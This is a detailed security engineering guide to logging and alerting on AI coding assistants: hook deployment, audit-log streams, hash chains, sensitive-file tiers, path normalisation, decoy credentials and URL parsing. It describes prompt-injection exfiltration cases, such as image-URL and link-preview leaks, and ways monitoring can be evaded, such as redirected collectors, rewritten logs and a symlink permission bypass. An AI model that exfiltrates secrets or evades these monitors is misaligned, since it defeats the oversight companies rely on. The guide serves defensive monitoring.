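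If the hook script answers Cursor before writing the log entry, Cursor may run the command before anything is recorded, so the log can't guarantee an entry for every action. A company that needs this guarantee has to write the entry first and block the command if the write fails, which means that a full disk stops work. Elastic accepts missing entries but recommends measuring the failures. Its log of failed tool calls showed when hooks began to malfunction after a Cursor update.

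Elastic spent the most time on two problems, neither of which produced an error. One is that Cursor splits the hook's command at spaces, so a script stored under `/Library/Application Support/` never runs. Elastic moved the script to a path without a space and left only the configuration file in that folder.

The other problem was that Cursor reads its hook configuration only at startup. Elastic's device-management software, which installs programs and settings on company laptops, reported success everywhere, but no events arrived because developers had left Cursor running after the files were installed. The software now checks whether Cursor is running and, if so, prompts the user to restart it.

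Elastic's Linux workstations had no device management at all. Cursor's administration console can send a hook configuration to every client enrolled in the company's account, but that configuration contains only a command, not the script that the command is supposed to run. Elastic solved this by putting the script inside the command:

1. The command carries a compressed copy of the script and the script's hash, computed with the standard SHA-256 function.
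2. Each time a hook fires, the command compares the installed script with that hash.
3. If the script is missing or out of date, the command unpacks its copy, checks the hash again and installs it.
4. The command then runs the script.

If any of these steps fails, the command still reports success to Cursor, so the worst result is again a missing log line. To release a new version, Elastic changes the command in the console, and each machine updates itself at its next hook. The same check should replace a script that someone has edited locally. The check can't help when a developer uses a personal Cursor account, because the console doesn't reach that account.

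Elastic also had to confirm that collection covered Cursor's command-line version, which developers use in scripts and automated builds. The command-line version runs the same hooks as the editor, and the log script tells the two apart by environment variables that only the editor sets. Running one test prompt on the command line and reading the last line of the log is enough to check this on one machine. Looking for the same event in the central store tests whether events get there from the machine.

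### GitHub Copilot's two records

GitHub offers two records of Copilot's activity. The better-known one, the enterprise audit log, covers changes to the Copilot plan and agent activity on the GitHub website, and keeps events for 180 days. A company that turns on only this log won't capture session data from developers' own machines, such as prompts sent to Copilot locally.

According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an administrator can find the agent's entries with the filter `actor:Copilot`. Each entry includes the action, for example `pull_request.create`, the person who initiated it, and an `agent_session_id` if an agent session caused the event. These entries help identify who started the work behind a pull request, but they can't show that Copilot read a private key on a laptop.

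The second record is session streaming, which GitHub released as a preview in July 2026. It includes prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's cloud agents, its command-line version, Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, and partner editors such as those from JetBrains and Eclipse. GitHub can send the records continuously to the company's SIEM, or an enterprise owner can request them through a REST API. The company has to enable each option separately.

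The preview is available only to companies that use either enterprise managed users, which are accounts the company creates and controls, or GitHub Enterprise Cloud with data residency, where GitHub stores the company's data in a chosen region. Other companies still need to collect the records themselves, for example through hooks in the command-line version.

The REST API returns only the last 48 hours. A script that runs at 6 p.m. on Friday and next at 9 a.m. on Monday permanently misses the first 15 hours of that 63-hour gap. The API works for a quick look at a recent incident, but an audit trail requires the stream.

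Each streamed record is a JSON document of at most 1 MB. If a record would exceed the limit, GitHub trims the `body` field, which holds the request or response, and adds `truncated: true`. When the body is complete, GitHub leaves out the `truncated` field, so a search for `truncated: false` finds nothing. Long sessions are probably the most likely to reach the limit, because an assistant resends the earlier conversation to the model with each request.

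The stream also takes some work to query. The tool calls are inside `body`, a string of JSON text, and the record identifies the user by number. GitHub documents no field outside `body` for the machine, the repository or the agent session, so an analyst has to match a streamed tool call to an endpoint alert by user and time.

### Shipping the record off the machine

The developer's laptop is the weakest place to keep log files as evidence. Elastic's script makes its log file readable only by the owner, but the owner is the developer, and the assistant runs under the same account. The developer, the assistant or malware under that account could change a line before the collection software forwards it. Elastic deletes its local files after 30 days and treats the central store as the real record.

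Sending events promptly shortens this period. Claude Code exports its log events every five seconds by default. Codex sends events in batches and sends any that remain when it shuts down, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. A crash could therefore lose the last batch. Codex's export is off by default. If an administrator configures the `[otel]` section but leaves the exporter at `none`, Codex records events but doesn't send them.

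Later steps can also lose or repeat events. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* describes what happens when a company pauses its audit log stream:

- GitHub holds events for seven days and sends them when the stream resumes.
- After a longer pause, the stream resumes from one week back, and older events are missing.
- After three weeks or more, it starts again from the present.

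The receiving system can have a stricter limit. The monitoring service Datadog accepts only logs up to 18 hours old, so a weekend pause can lose data that GitHub still had. GitHub also guarantees at-least-once delivery, so some events arrive twice. The `event_id` field on Copilot's session records helps remove duplicates before counting.

### Fixing the collector's address

If a developer can send the log to a different address, none of the protection at the central store matters. In Claude Code, an administrator can set the collector's address in managed settings, a configuration that takes precedence over the developer's own:

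```json
{
  "env": {
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT": "https://collector.example.com:4318",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_PROTOCOL": "http/protobuf",
    "OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS": "1",
    "OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER": "otlp",
    "CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY": "1"
  }
}
```

OpenTelemetry allows a separate address for each type of data, and a specific address normally overrides the general one. When managed settings contain `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT`, Claude Code removes any specific addresses the developer has set. It also removes them when managed settings contain the collector's credentials, which would otherwise go to a server the company didn't choose. Versions before 2.1.217 didn't do this, so a company that relies on this protection should require version 2.1.217 or later.

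Managed settings also need to contain `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER`, which determines whether Claude Code sends log events at all. Otherwise, a developer can turn the export off or redirect it to the screen, even if the address is fixed. The example above therefore sets this variable, along with the one that adds tool arguments.

In Codex, the equivalent protection was weaker as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which are starting values. Requirements cover the sandbox, approvals, hooks and several other settings, but the telemetry settings are managed defaults. A user can therefore change them during a session, and Codex restores them at the next start. But a malicious repository can't change them, because Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's configuration file.

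To keep a Codex record that users can't turn off, a company can require a logging hook instead. An administrator can force hooks on and define the company's own in `requirements.toml`. Codex doesn't distribute the hook's script, so the company has to install it separately, which is the same problem Elastic had with Cursor's console.

Codex also fails open when it retrieves requirements from OpenAI's servers. If it finds no valid saved copy and the download then fails, it starts without them. A second copy in the machine's system folder or macOS device-management profile keeps the requirements available if this happens.

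OpenAI also keeps its own logs of Codex activity for Enterprise and Edu customers, on its Compliance Platform. That record depends on which account the developer uses. OpenAI requires its staff to log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, partly so that their activity appears in these logs.

### Append-only storage and separate administrators

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. GitHub's setup instructions come close to this by giving its stream very few permissions. In Amazon S3, the stream can only write objects. In Azure, the administrator selects only the Create and Write permissions. Someone who steals the stream's credentials can't read or delete the archive.

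Permission to write to a log can also let the sender overwrite earlier records. In S3, writing an object under an existing name replaces it, unless the company has turned on versioning, which keeps the earlier copy. A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting stored versions for a fixed period. Both are settings on the storage service, so the log's sender can't weaken them.

Claude Code runs under the developer's account, so the developer can normally read any fixed token for the collector in its settings and could use it to submit invented events. Append-only storage would preserve those events along with the real ones. When Claude Code sends data over HTTP, it can instead run a script that fetches a fresh token, every 29 minutes by default. If each token belongs to one person, the collector can reject an event that names someone else.

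The people who administer laptops should not also administer the log store. Otherwise, an attacker who steals one administrator account could turn off log collection, delete the history and remove the alert that would have reported either. In a small company, one person may have to do both jobs, but it still helps to use a separate account for the log store and keep a copy of the log that neither account can delete.

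### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a secure one such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. Each entry in the chain stores a hash of its own record joined to the previous entry's hash:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)`

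The symbol `||` means joining the two pieces end to end. In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, each record is a three-digit number, the chain starts from `h_0 = 00`, and H is the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Record | Input to H | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `318`: the assistant fetches a GitHub issue | `00318` | `27` |
| 2 | `412`: it reads `~/.aws/credentials` | `27412` | `58` |
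| 3 | `507`: it sends data to an outside address | `58507` | `16` |

Suppose an intruder later changes the second record to `112`, which stands for reading `README.md`. A checker recalculates the hash of `27112` and gets 49, but the log contains 58. If the intruder also replaces 58 with 49, the third entry no longer matches, because `49507` gives 37 and the log contains 16. If the intruder deletes the second entry instead, the checker joins the third record to the first hash and gets 56 from `27507`, which doesn't match 16 either.

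An intruder can still delete the third entry undetected, because the two that remain pass every check. An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can also change the second record and recalculate the hashes from that point on, storing 49 and 37, and that log passes too. The company can detect both changes if it has kept a copy of the latest hash, 16, somewhere the intruder can't reach. A collector might send its latest hash to a separately administered store every few minutes, which would leave only the entries since the last copy exposed.

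The third gap is that a hash chain can't detect a record that was false from the start. If the hook writes `112` when the assistant actually reads the credentials file, the chain stores 49 and then 37, and every later check succeeds. This is another reason to keep a second source.

The toy function is too weak for real use. Putting the record `509` in second place also gives 58, so an intruder could replace `412` with it without changing any hash. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is computationally infeasible.

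The central collector is a better place to build the chain than the laptop, where any program running as the developer could rebuild it. However, a chain built at the collector protects events only from the moment they arrive. It should cover the events exactly as received, including duplicates, because removing duplicates from the chained copy later would make the check fail even though nobody tampered with the log. Starting a new chain each day lets the company delete old logs on schedule without breaking the check on the rest.

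### Detecting missing logs

To find machines that send no events, Elastic recommends comparing the log with an independent inventory of the programs on each machine, such as one from the open-source tool osquery. If a machine has the assistant but sends no events, someone needs to find out why.

A hypothetical company's inventory lists 500 laptops with Cursor. In the past week, 460 sent events and 40 did not. Endpoint records show that Cursor ran on 12 of those 40. The company investigates these 12 first, and the likely causes include a missing restart, a broken script, a personal account and deliberate removal. The other 28 probably have a copy that nobody uses. The company also checks for machines that send events but aren't in the inventory, because they mean that the inventory is incomplete or that someone is submitting false events.

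A weekly comparison is too slow to catch someone who turns off logging before an attack, so the company needs an alert for any active machine that stops sending events. Elastic treats the gap itself as a signal, since a developer with administrator rights can always remove the hooks but can't easily hide the missing events.

An alert for missing log records needs evidence of activity from another source, or it will fire whenever a laptop is closed or a developer is on holiday. For Claude Code in a terminal, the endpoint software's record of a running process is fairly good evidence. For Cursor it is weaker, because a developer may have the editor open all day without using the assistant. A company could start by alerting after an hour without records for Claude Code and a full working day for Cursor, then adjust both thresholds to its own data.

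Administrators can also use Claude Code's events to check the record its hooks produce. At the start of each session, Claude Code emits a `hook_registered` event for every configured hook, including whether the hook came from company policy. If a session sends other events but no registration for the policy hook, the hook is missing, even though the machine is still reporting. Another event, `hook_execution_complete`, counts the hooks that failed without blocking anything, which helps detect a script that is present but broken.

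The link to the central store can also fail. GitHub tests each audit log stream every 24 hours and emails the enterprise owners if the configuration is wrong. The customer then has six days to fix it before events start to disappear. The test is meant to stop streams from failing silently, according to GitHub's *Audit Log Streaming Health Check is Generally Available* (2024). Enterprise owners may not be the people who run the SIEM, so the warning should also go to the security team.

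Claude Code's `event.sequence` counter can reveal smaller losses. If the events in one session carry the numbers 40, 41 and 44, two events are probably missing. The check has to run before any filter that drops events, or it will report the filtered events as lost.

The counter restarts with each process, so a drop from 44 to 3 in a resumed session doesn't indicate lost events. A session that began with `/clear` can also start at event 45 without any loss, because the process kept running. An analyst should sort each session's events by time, split them wherever the number falls, and look for gaps within each part. This check can't detect the loss of the last events before a process ends, because their absence leaves no gap in the numbers.

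## Writing alerts for sensitive file access

An alert rule for sensitive files needs a list of those files and a way to recognise each one however its path is written, neither of which the log contains.

### Sort files into four tiers

| Tier | Files | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System password files and private keys | `/etc/shadow`, `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, `*.key` |
| 2 | Cloud, package-registry and other SSH credentials | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.config/gcloud/`, `~/.npmrc`, `~/.kube/config`, the rest of `~/.ssh/` |
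| 3 | Project settings that may contain secrets | `.env`, `.env.local`, `.env.production` |
| 4 | Ordinary source and everything else | `src/invoice.py`, `README.md`, `.env.example` |

Truffle Security's *What secrets to expect on your filesystem* is a good source of entries for the second tier because it lists where common developer tools leave credentials by default. For example, `npm login` writes a publishing token to `~/.npmrc` in plain text. Attackers stole this kind of token in the Nx attack. A `.env` file holds a project's settings, often including database passwords and keys for outside services.

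The order depends partly on how hard a secret is to replace. A company can cancel an npm token in one place, but it may have installed the public half of an SSH key on dozens of servers. The tool grith, which scores an assistant's actions before allowing them, uses much the same order. Its *Static path matching* lists default scores of 5.0 for SSH private keys and `/etc/shadow`, 4.0 for AWS credentials and 3.0 for `.env` files.

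The first tier includes both files that need elevated privileges and files that any of the developer's programs can open. `/etc/shadow` holds the password hashes of a Linux machine's accounts, and normally only the administrator account, root, can read it. An assistant running as the developer gets a permission error, but the attempt still deserves an alert. A successful read means that the assistant had administrator rights, perhaps through `sudo`, and the investigator has to explain those too. In contrast, the operating system lets the assistant read the developer's own SSH key whether or not the task needs it, so the alert rule has to distinguish reads the task needs from those it doesn't.

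Most files in `/etc` are harmless to read. grith's *Sensitive path heuristic* gives reading `/etc/hosts` a score of only 0.5, low enough to pass automatically. Even `/etc/passwd`, despite its name, is readable by every account and normally contains no passwords on modern Linux systems.

A file's tier can also depend on the operation. Elastic's ready-made detection rule, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), includes shell startup files such as `.zshrc` because a write there can run an attacker's command every time the developer opens a terminal. Writes to these files fit tier 2, and most reads fit tier 4. A `.pem` file may hold a private key or only public certificates, which a hook can distinguish by checking for a `PRIVATE KEY` header.

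### Normalise the path before matching

This rule looks correct for a developer whose home directory is `/Users/jdoe`:

```
if event.file_path starts with "/Users/jdoe/.aws/":
    alert
```

On a Mac, with the assistant working in `/Users/jdoe/work/billing-api`, it misses all four of these reads of the same credentials file:

| Path in the log | Why the rule misses it |
|---|---|
| `~/.aws/credentials` | The text starts with `~` |
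| `../../.aws/credentials` | The path is relative to the project folder |
| `/Users/jdoe/.AWS/credentials` | macOS normally ignores upper and lower case, but the text comparison doesn't |
| `docs/setup.txt` | The file is a symbolic link, a pointer to another file |

Normalising the path fixes all four:

1. Replace `~` and `$HOME` with the user's home directory.
2. Join a relative path to the assistant's working directory at that moment.
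3. Follow symbolic links and `..` with the operating system's own function. Deleting `..` from the text first can give the wrong answer when a link comes before it.
4. Convert Windows separators, so that `C:\Users\jdoe` and the patterns use the same form.
5. Ignore case on Windows and macOS, but usually not on Linux, where `.aws` and `.AWS` are different folders.

The hook has to resolve the path on the laptop, because the SIEM can't follow a link on a machine it has no access to. If the assistant is about to create a file, the hook resolves the folder instead. It should log both the original path and the resolved one. *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules*, from Sysdig, which sells runtime security software, has separate fields for the original and resolved versions of both the file path and the working directory.

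GCVE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) reports that Claude Code versions before 2.1.7 could read a forbidden file such as `/etc/passwd` through a symbolic link without triggering the permission rule that denied access to it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes the current behaviour: a deny rule applies if either the link or its target matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do. An alert rule should also apply if either path matches, and it should use the stricter of the two paths' tiers.

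Links also affect the test for whether a file is inside the repository. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the example of `/repo/exports/latest`, a link to `/private/payroll`. The test has to use the resolved path because the link is inside the repository but the data is outside it.

Normalisation can't detect a copy. If the assistant runs `cp ~/.aws/credentials notes.txt` and then reads `notes.txt`, only the first command contains a sensitive path. A link can also change between the hook's check and the read.

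Alert patterns may need different syntax when teams reuse them as Claude Code deny rules. In a deny rule, `/Users/alice/file` is relative to the project root, and an absolute path starts with two slashes. `Read(.env)` covers only the current directory and the folders below it, so blocking access to a `.env` file in a neighbouring project requires `Read(//**/.env)`.

### The rule in pseudocode

The rule has three outcomes. `RECORD` keeps the event without notifying anyone, `REVIEW` adds it to a list that someone reads each day, and `ALERT` notifies an analyst.

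```
check(event):
    path    = absolute(event.path, event.cwd, event.home)
    target  = resolve_links(path)
    tier    = strictest(tier_of(path, event.operation),
                        tier_of(target, event.operation))
    outside = target not inside resolve_links(event.repo_folder)
    named   = event.named_in_request      # yes, no or unknown

    if target in DECOYS:
        level = ALERT
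    else if (event.program, target) in EXPECTED_PROGRAMS:
        level = RECORD
    else if tier == 1:
        level = ALERT
    else if tier == 2:
        if event.operation == "read" and named == yes:
            level = REVIEW
        else:
            level = ALERT
    else if tier == 3:
        if event.decision == "reject":
            level = REVIEW
        else if named != yes and (outside or event.operation == "write"):
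            level = REVIEW
        else:
            level = RECORD
    else:
        level = RECORD

    obtained = (event.operation == "read" and event.success)
    return level, obtained
```

The location test needs the path to the repository's folder on that machine. The hook has to add this path because Claude Code's repository field holds a web address. A tier 1 read raises an alert even if the developer asked for it, because the model's provider receives the key either way. Test keys in a repository are a common exception, so `tier_of` can check a short list of exact, reviewed paths and put those in tier 4.

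Claude Code treats file reads, and shell commands such as `cat` and `grep`, as read-only and normally runs them without asking. Permission for a read therefore rarely means that a person considered it. A refusal is more informative, so the rule sends even a refused `.env` read to review. For the built-in `Read` tool, the company's hook has to supply the path of the refused read.

`obtained` marks successful reads, after which the company should plan to replace the secret.

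To set `named`, a hook can compare the file's name with the developer's prompts on the laptop and send only the result, which keeps the prompts out of the central log. It should check earlier prompts in the session too, because a developer may name a file once and then type "try again". It must ignore text from web pages, files and tool results, or an attacker could make a read look authorised by mentioning the file in a README. The test is crude, so an analyst will have to close some false alerts. For example, "Fix the AWS login" doesn't name `~/.aws/credentials`, although opening that file may be a sensible first step.

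### When a command or script opens the file

If the assistant runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, the path is in the text of the shell command, so a rule that searches only the path field misses it. The collector can extract paths from common commands and pass them to the same rule. Anthropic does something similar for deny rules, which cover `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `sed` as well as the built-in tools. But extraction can miss paths that a command builds from variables, as well as files opened by a script that the assistant runs with a command such as `python build.py`.

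Prempti, an experimental tool that checks tool calls against rules from the open-source security project Falco, has the same limit. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* gives the example of an assistant that compiles a malicious program and runs it. Prempti records the commands `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but not what `./main` does.

Operating-system file events fill this gap, but an analyst has to link the program that opened the file to the assistant. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a recorded session in which the assistant went through its loop five times in ten seconds. The developer saw one response, while the operating system recorded 64 program launches. Hernández and Lo Prete first identify the assistant's main process, then attribute that process's descendants to the assistant. Sysdig also attaches the assistant's session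 identifier to file events where it can recover the identifier, so an analyst can match those events to the hook's record.

Elastic's ready-made rule lacks that link. It requires the process that opens the file to have an assistant's name, such as `claude` or `cursor`. When Claude Code starts a shell that runs `cat`, `cat` opens the file and the rule doesn't fire. On Linux, the rule receives events only when a program creates a file, so it can't detect reads.

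For Linux, Elastic's *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd* (2026) uses the system's audit service to detect reads. It raises an alert when programs such as `cat`, `python` or `node` open `/etc/shadow`, root's SSH keys or root's cloud credentials. It leaves out ordinary home directories, so a company has to extend the rule with each user's paths and tell the audit service to watch them:

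```
auditctl -w /home/jdoe/.aws/credentials -p r -k ai-secret-read
```

This rule isn't specific to AI assistants, and Elastic warns that backup programs and scanners can trigger it.

File events also bring a new kind of false alarm. The `aws` command opens `~/.aws/credentials` whenever it uses a key stored there, and `ssh` may open a private key to connect to a server. If an assistant runs `aws s3 ls` for a legitimate task, the file event is genuine, but the key's text normally stays within the `aws` program. `EXPECTED_PROGRAMS` in the pseudocode lists such pairs of programs and files as exceptions. It should identify each program by its full path or, better, its hash, since an attacker can name a script `aws`. These exceptions can also hide misuse, because an assistant can misuse a key through `aws` without reading the key itself.

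Companies that also want to block reads need two controls. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, the sandbox's `denyRead` setting covers shell commands and their child processes, but not the built-in `Read` tool. Permission rules cover the `Read` tool, and companies can prevent users from overriding these rules.

### What Elastic's credential query found

Elastic searches its Cursor log for credentials files and paths that end in `.env` or `.pem`, then counts the matches by user, machine and path. The search matched `.env` files constantly because assistants look there for connection settings.

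A single `.env` read is therefore weak evidence, even in suspicious circumstances. SafeDep's *Gryph* describes a case in which Claude Code read a `.env` file and then ran a Python one-liner while working on a public GitHub issue, where anyone could have planted instructions. Claude Code was checking whether it needed to set environment variables before calling GitHub's command-line tool, and the Python code only extracted data from the response.

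Elastic also learned that the pattern `*credentials*` was too broad, because it matched project and plan files with that word somewhere in their names. The team replaced it with one anchored to the file name:

```
.*/credentials(\.[A-Za-z0-9]+)?$
```

This matches `credentials` and `credentials.json` but not `credentials-migration-plan.md`. It also misses `application_default_credentials.json`, which holds Google Cloud credentials, so a team that anchors its patterns has to list such names separately. The pattern requires a forward slash, so it would also miss a Windows path logged with backslashes.

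The query has other gaps. The pattern `*.env` doesn't match `.env.local` or `.env.production`. The output column is called `reads`, but the query doesn't filter by event type, so it also counts edits to the same files. Adding a condition for Cursor's `beforeReadFile` event would fix that. Elastic warns that a search returns 1,000 rows by default, so a result with exactly that many is probably incomplete.

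### Baselines, and the weeks before one exists

Because `.env` reads are routine, Elastic compares them with a baseline, the machine's normal rate. In its example, a machine usually shows about four such reads a day, so twenty in an hour from outside the working repository are worth a look. Assuming an eight-hour day, that is about forty times the usual rate.

The location of the files matters at least as much as the number read, because an assistant's reads come in bursts. If a developer asks it to rename a setting across a repository with twenty services, it may legitimately read twenty `.env` files within a minute. Reading twenty `.env` files from other projects would be much harder to explain. Counting distinct files is also better than counting events, since an assistant may read one file several times while fixing a bug.

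Hernández and Lo Prete point out that baselines are harder to establish for an assistant than for a conventional program, because an assistant's behaviour changes with every prompt. That is a good reason to keep the baseline narrow. The number of different `.env` files a machine's assistants read outside the current repository should vary much less than their overall activity.

In the first weeks there is no history of file access to compare with. The rules for tiers 1 and 2 don't need that history, so they can run from the first day. For `.env` files, a company can start with a fixed limit, such as ten different files outside the repository in an hour, and collect four weeks of data before setting limits for individual machines. During this period, Prempti can run in monitor mode, which logs what its rules would have done without blocking anything.

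Someone should check the heaviest readers before the company accepts those weeks as normal, because if an assistant was already copying secrets, the baseline will include that activity. New employees and new laptops have no history, so they can use their team's baseline until they have their own.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken or canary token, is a fake secret that no legitimate task uses, such as an AWS key in `~/backup/old-laptop/credentials`. The file has no baseline of normal reads, so a read that names it directly is usually strong evidence that something is searching for secrets.

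A decoy can provide a second, stronger alert if it contains a real key with no permissions. The cloud provider can then log attempts to use the key. A logged attempt means someone or something extracted the key and tried it, which a file event alone can't show.

Harmless programs can also open the decoy file. Backup software, virus scanners and desktop search may read everything in the home directory, and secret scanners look for text like the fake key in the decoy. An assistant can open it too, if it runs `grep -r` across the home directory to find every mention of an old server name for a developer. The log of that search may show only the folder, while the operating system records a read of the decoy. An analyst should check whether the same program opened thousands of neighbouring files within a few seconds. If so, it was probably running a bulk search, although an attacker can run one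 too. If the search returned text from the decoy, the model has received the fake key and may try to use it.

Placing decoys outside repositories and indexed folders avoids many of these alerts. The list of decoys should stay on the central server, since an attacker who finds it on the laptop will know which files to avoid.

Decoys detect only searches that reach them. In the Nx attack, many of the AI tools' searches covered only Nx's directory, so a decoy in the home directory would not have detected them.

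### Published path lists

Several tools publish default lists of sensitive files, which can save some work. SafeDep's project description, *Gryph* (2026), lists patterns that include `.env`, `*.pem`, `*.key`, `*secret*`, `.ssh/**` and `.aws/**`. The *Default Configuration* for guardrails, a tool that blocks access by path, turns on only the rule for `.env` and similar project files. The rules for SSH and GPG keys are off until the user enables them.

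| List | `.env` files | SSH private keys | AWS credentials | Response to a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flags the event |
| grith | Yes, except templates | Yes | Yes | Adds to a score |
| guardrails | Yes, for a few exact names | Off by default | No | Blocks access |
| Prempti | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blocks access, unless in monitor mode |
| Elastic's ready-made rule | No | No | Yes | Raises a high-severity alert |

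Elastic's description of its rule mentions SSH keys, but the query contains no private-key names. It mostly covers browser passwords, cookies and cloud tokens. The query also omits `.env`, which makes more sense because assistants read those files so often. None of the lists from grith, guardrails and Elastic includes `.npmrc`, so a company that publishes npm packages should add it.

The broad patterns need the most care. Gryph's `*secret*` has the same weakness as Elastic's original `*credentials*`. grith has a similar rule for suspicious names, but it matches only whole words and skips source code, documentation and installed packages. Its rules for `.env`, `*.pem` and SSH keys still apply inside installed packages, where an attacker could hide a real credential. agentjail, another blocking tool, includes `~/Downloads` and `~/Desktop`. These folders may well contain private files, but blocking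 them would repeatedly interrupt a developer who often saves screenshots there for the assistant.

A tool can also mishandle the files its list flags as sensitive. According to its description, Gryph never stores the content of sensitive files, but GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Safedep/Gryph package* (2026) reports that text written to such files remained in Gryph's database at the default logging level. A quick test is to have the assistant write a fake password to a `.env` file and then search the database for it.

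### Six accesses through the rule

The examples below assume a Linux machine with the repository in `/home/jdoe/work/billing-api`. In the `build.py` row, the script opens the credentials file itself, so detecting the read requires an operating-system event, which the collector has matched to the assistant's session and the permission decision for the command. Reading the project's own `.env` file produces no alert, although the model has received any secrets in it. A company that can't accept this should keep real secrets out of `.env` files or block the reads, because alerting on all of them would make the other alerts hard to find.

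| Access | Tier | Location | Permission decision | Named in request | Contents obtained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to `src/invoice.py` | 4 | Inside | Accept | Yes | Not a read | `RECORD` |
| Read of `.env` | 3 | Inside | Accept | No | Yes | `RECORD` |
| Read of `../payroll/.env` | 3 | Outside | Accept | No | Yes | `REVIEW` |
| Read of `~/.npmrc` | 2 | Outside | Accept | Yes | Yes | `REVIEW` |
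| `python build.py` reads `~/.aws/credentials` | 2 | Outside | Accept, for the command | No | Yes, by the script | `ALERT` |
| Read of `/etc/shadow` | 1 | Outside | Reject, by a hook | No | No | `ALERT` |

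## Writing alerts for unexpected URLs and network destinations

An alert on a sensitive file means that the model may have received a secret. To judge whether the secret went any further, an analyst needs to know which outside addresses the session contacted. "External link" is too loose a term for writing that rule, because it can mean any of four things:

| Kind of link | Example | Record that reveals it | What the record leaves open |
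|---|---|---|---|
| URL the assistant fetches | A documentation page | `tool_result` for the fetch tool, or a hook | Where the site redirected the request |
| Address in a shell command | `curl https://files.example.net/setup.sh` | The full command, from either source | Whether the command contacted that address, and which others it contacted |
| Remote MCP server | A hosted issue tracker | `mcp_server_connection`, plus the server's configuration | Where the server sends the data next |
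| Link or image in the assistant's answer | An image reference in a summary | `assistant_response`, if the company logs response text | Whether any software opened it |

Shell commands are the hardest to read. `grep -r "https://old-api.example.com" .` doesn't contact the address it contains, and `npm install` may contact several addresses without listing any. Some combinations are still worth searching for, such as Elastic's search for commands that contain `curl` and pass the result to `sh` or `bash`, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. The search matches the text `| sh`, so it also finds `curl ... | shasum`, which only computes a checksum. It misses `wget`, `| sudo bash`, and a script that the assistant downloads with one command and runs with the next. This kind of command is the official installation method for many developer tools, so the results belong on a review list.

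The `mcp_server_connection` event that Anthropic documents can include an MCP server's configured name and connection type, but not its address. Whoever writes the configuration chooses the name, so a server named `github` in a newly cloned project can point to any address. The company has to look up the address in the configuration file, and Elastic offers osquery searches that inventory those files. A connection type of `stdio` means the server is a program on the same machine, but that program can still make outside connections.

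Software can open a link in the assistant's answer without anyone clicking it. Willison (2023), in *21st December 2023*, describes how injected instructions could make ChatGPT write an image reference with private data encoded in its address. When the chat page loaded the image, it sent the data to the attacker's server. Willison (2024), in *21st August 2024*, describes a similar problem in Slack and Discord, which fetch any posted link to build a preview. Slack's servers fetch the link, so the developer's laptop never connects to the attacker's address and the company's proxy has no record of it. A program that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its messages, which is sensible for any assistant that posts there.

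Claude Code's `assistant_response` event covers only the text of the model's replies. If the assistant writes a link into a README or posts it through an MCP server, the link is in the tool call's arguments.

A URL in text is weaker evidence than a logged connection because it shows only that the address came up in the session. A connection record shows that a program tried to reach the address, when it tried, and often how much data it sent. The rule below raises a full alert only when there is evidence of a connection attempt.

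### Find the real destination

A rule that searches for `github.com` anywhere in a URL will accept many addresses that have nothing to do with GitHub. The rule should compare the parsed host instead:

1. Parse the URL with a library that follows WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that browsers use, and take the host.
2. Discard the user-information part, which is any user name or password before an `@` sign.
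3. Convert the host to lower-case ASCII. International names then start with `xn--`. Remove a final dot, because the standard treats `example.com.` and `example.com` as different hosts.
4. Convert unusual number formats to an ordinary IP address.
5. Find the registrable domain, the part of the name that one person or company can register.
6. Repeat these steps for every redirect in the record.

A library that follows the standard does most of this in one call. These five URLs show why it matters:

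| URL in the log | Host after parsing | Registrable domain | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://github.com.example.net/login` | `github.com.example.net` | `example.net` | The owner of `example.net` can create any subdomain |
| `https://github.com@files.example.net/setup.sh` | `files.example.net` | `example.net` | `github.com` is a user name here |
| `https://gіthub.com/login` | `xn--gthub-n2e.com` | `xn--gthub-n2e.com` | The second letter is Cyrillic |
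| `https://example-user.github.io/guide` | `example-user.github.io` | `example-user.github.io` | Each name under `github.io` belongs to a different GitHub user |
| `http://2852039166/latest/meta-data/` | `169.254.169.254` | None | The number is an IP address in another format |

Cloud providers use the address in the last row to give a virtual machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials, so a request to it from a cloud development machine deserves an alert. Other bare IP addresses need separate treatment. `127.0.0.1` is the developer's own machine, and assistants contact it constantly to test web applications. A public IP address without a name is less common and worth a review.

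The `github.io` row depends on the Public Suffix List, a shared list of domain endings under which separate parties can register names. It includes ordinary endings such as `com` and services such as `github.io`. The list changes a few times a week, so one download a day is enough. WHATWG warns that different programs have different copies and that the list can't provide a hard security boundary. The list is better for grouping and counting destinations than for deciding which ones to allow.

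An allowlist entry for `github.com` should match only hosts that equal `github.com` or end in `.github.com`. The leading dot keeps out `notgithub.com`. Some libraries also report whether a domain ending belongs to the official domain system or to a private company. In pkg.go.dev's example for Go's library, `foo.co.uk` has an official ending and `foo.dyndns.org` has a private one. The log should record which type of ending a host has, because a private ending often indicates a hosting service where anyone can get a name in minutes.

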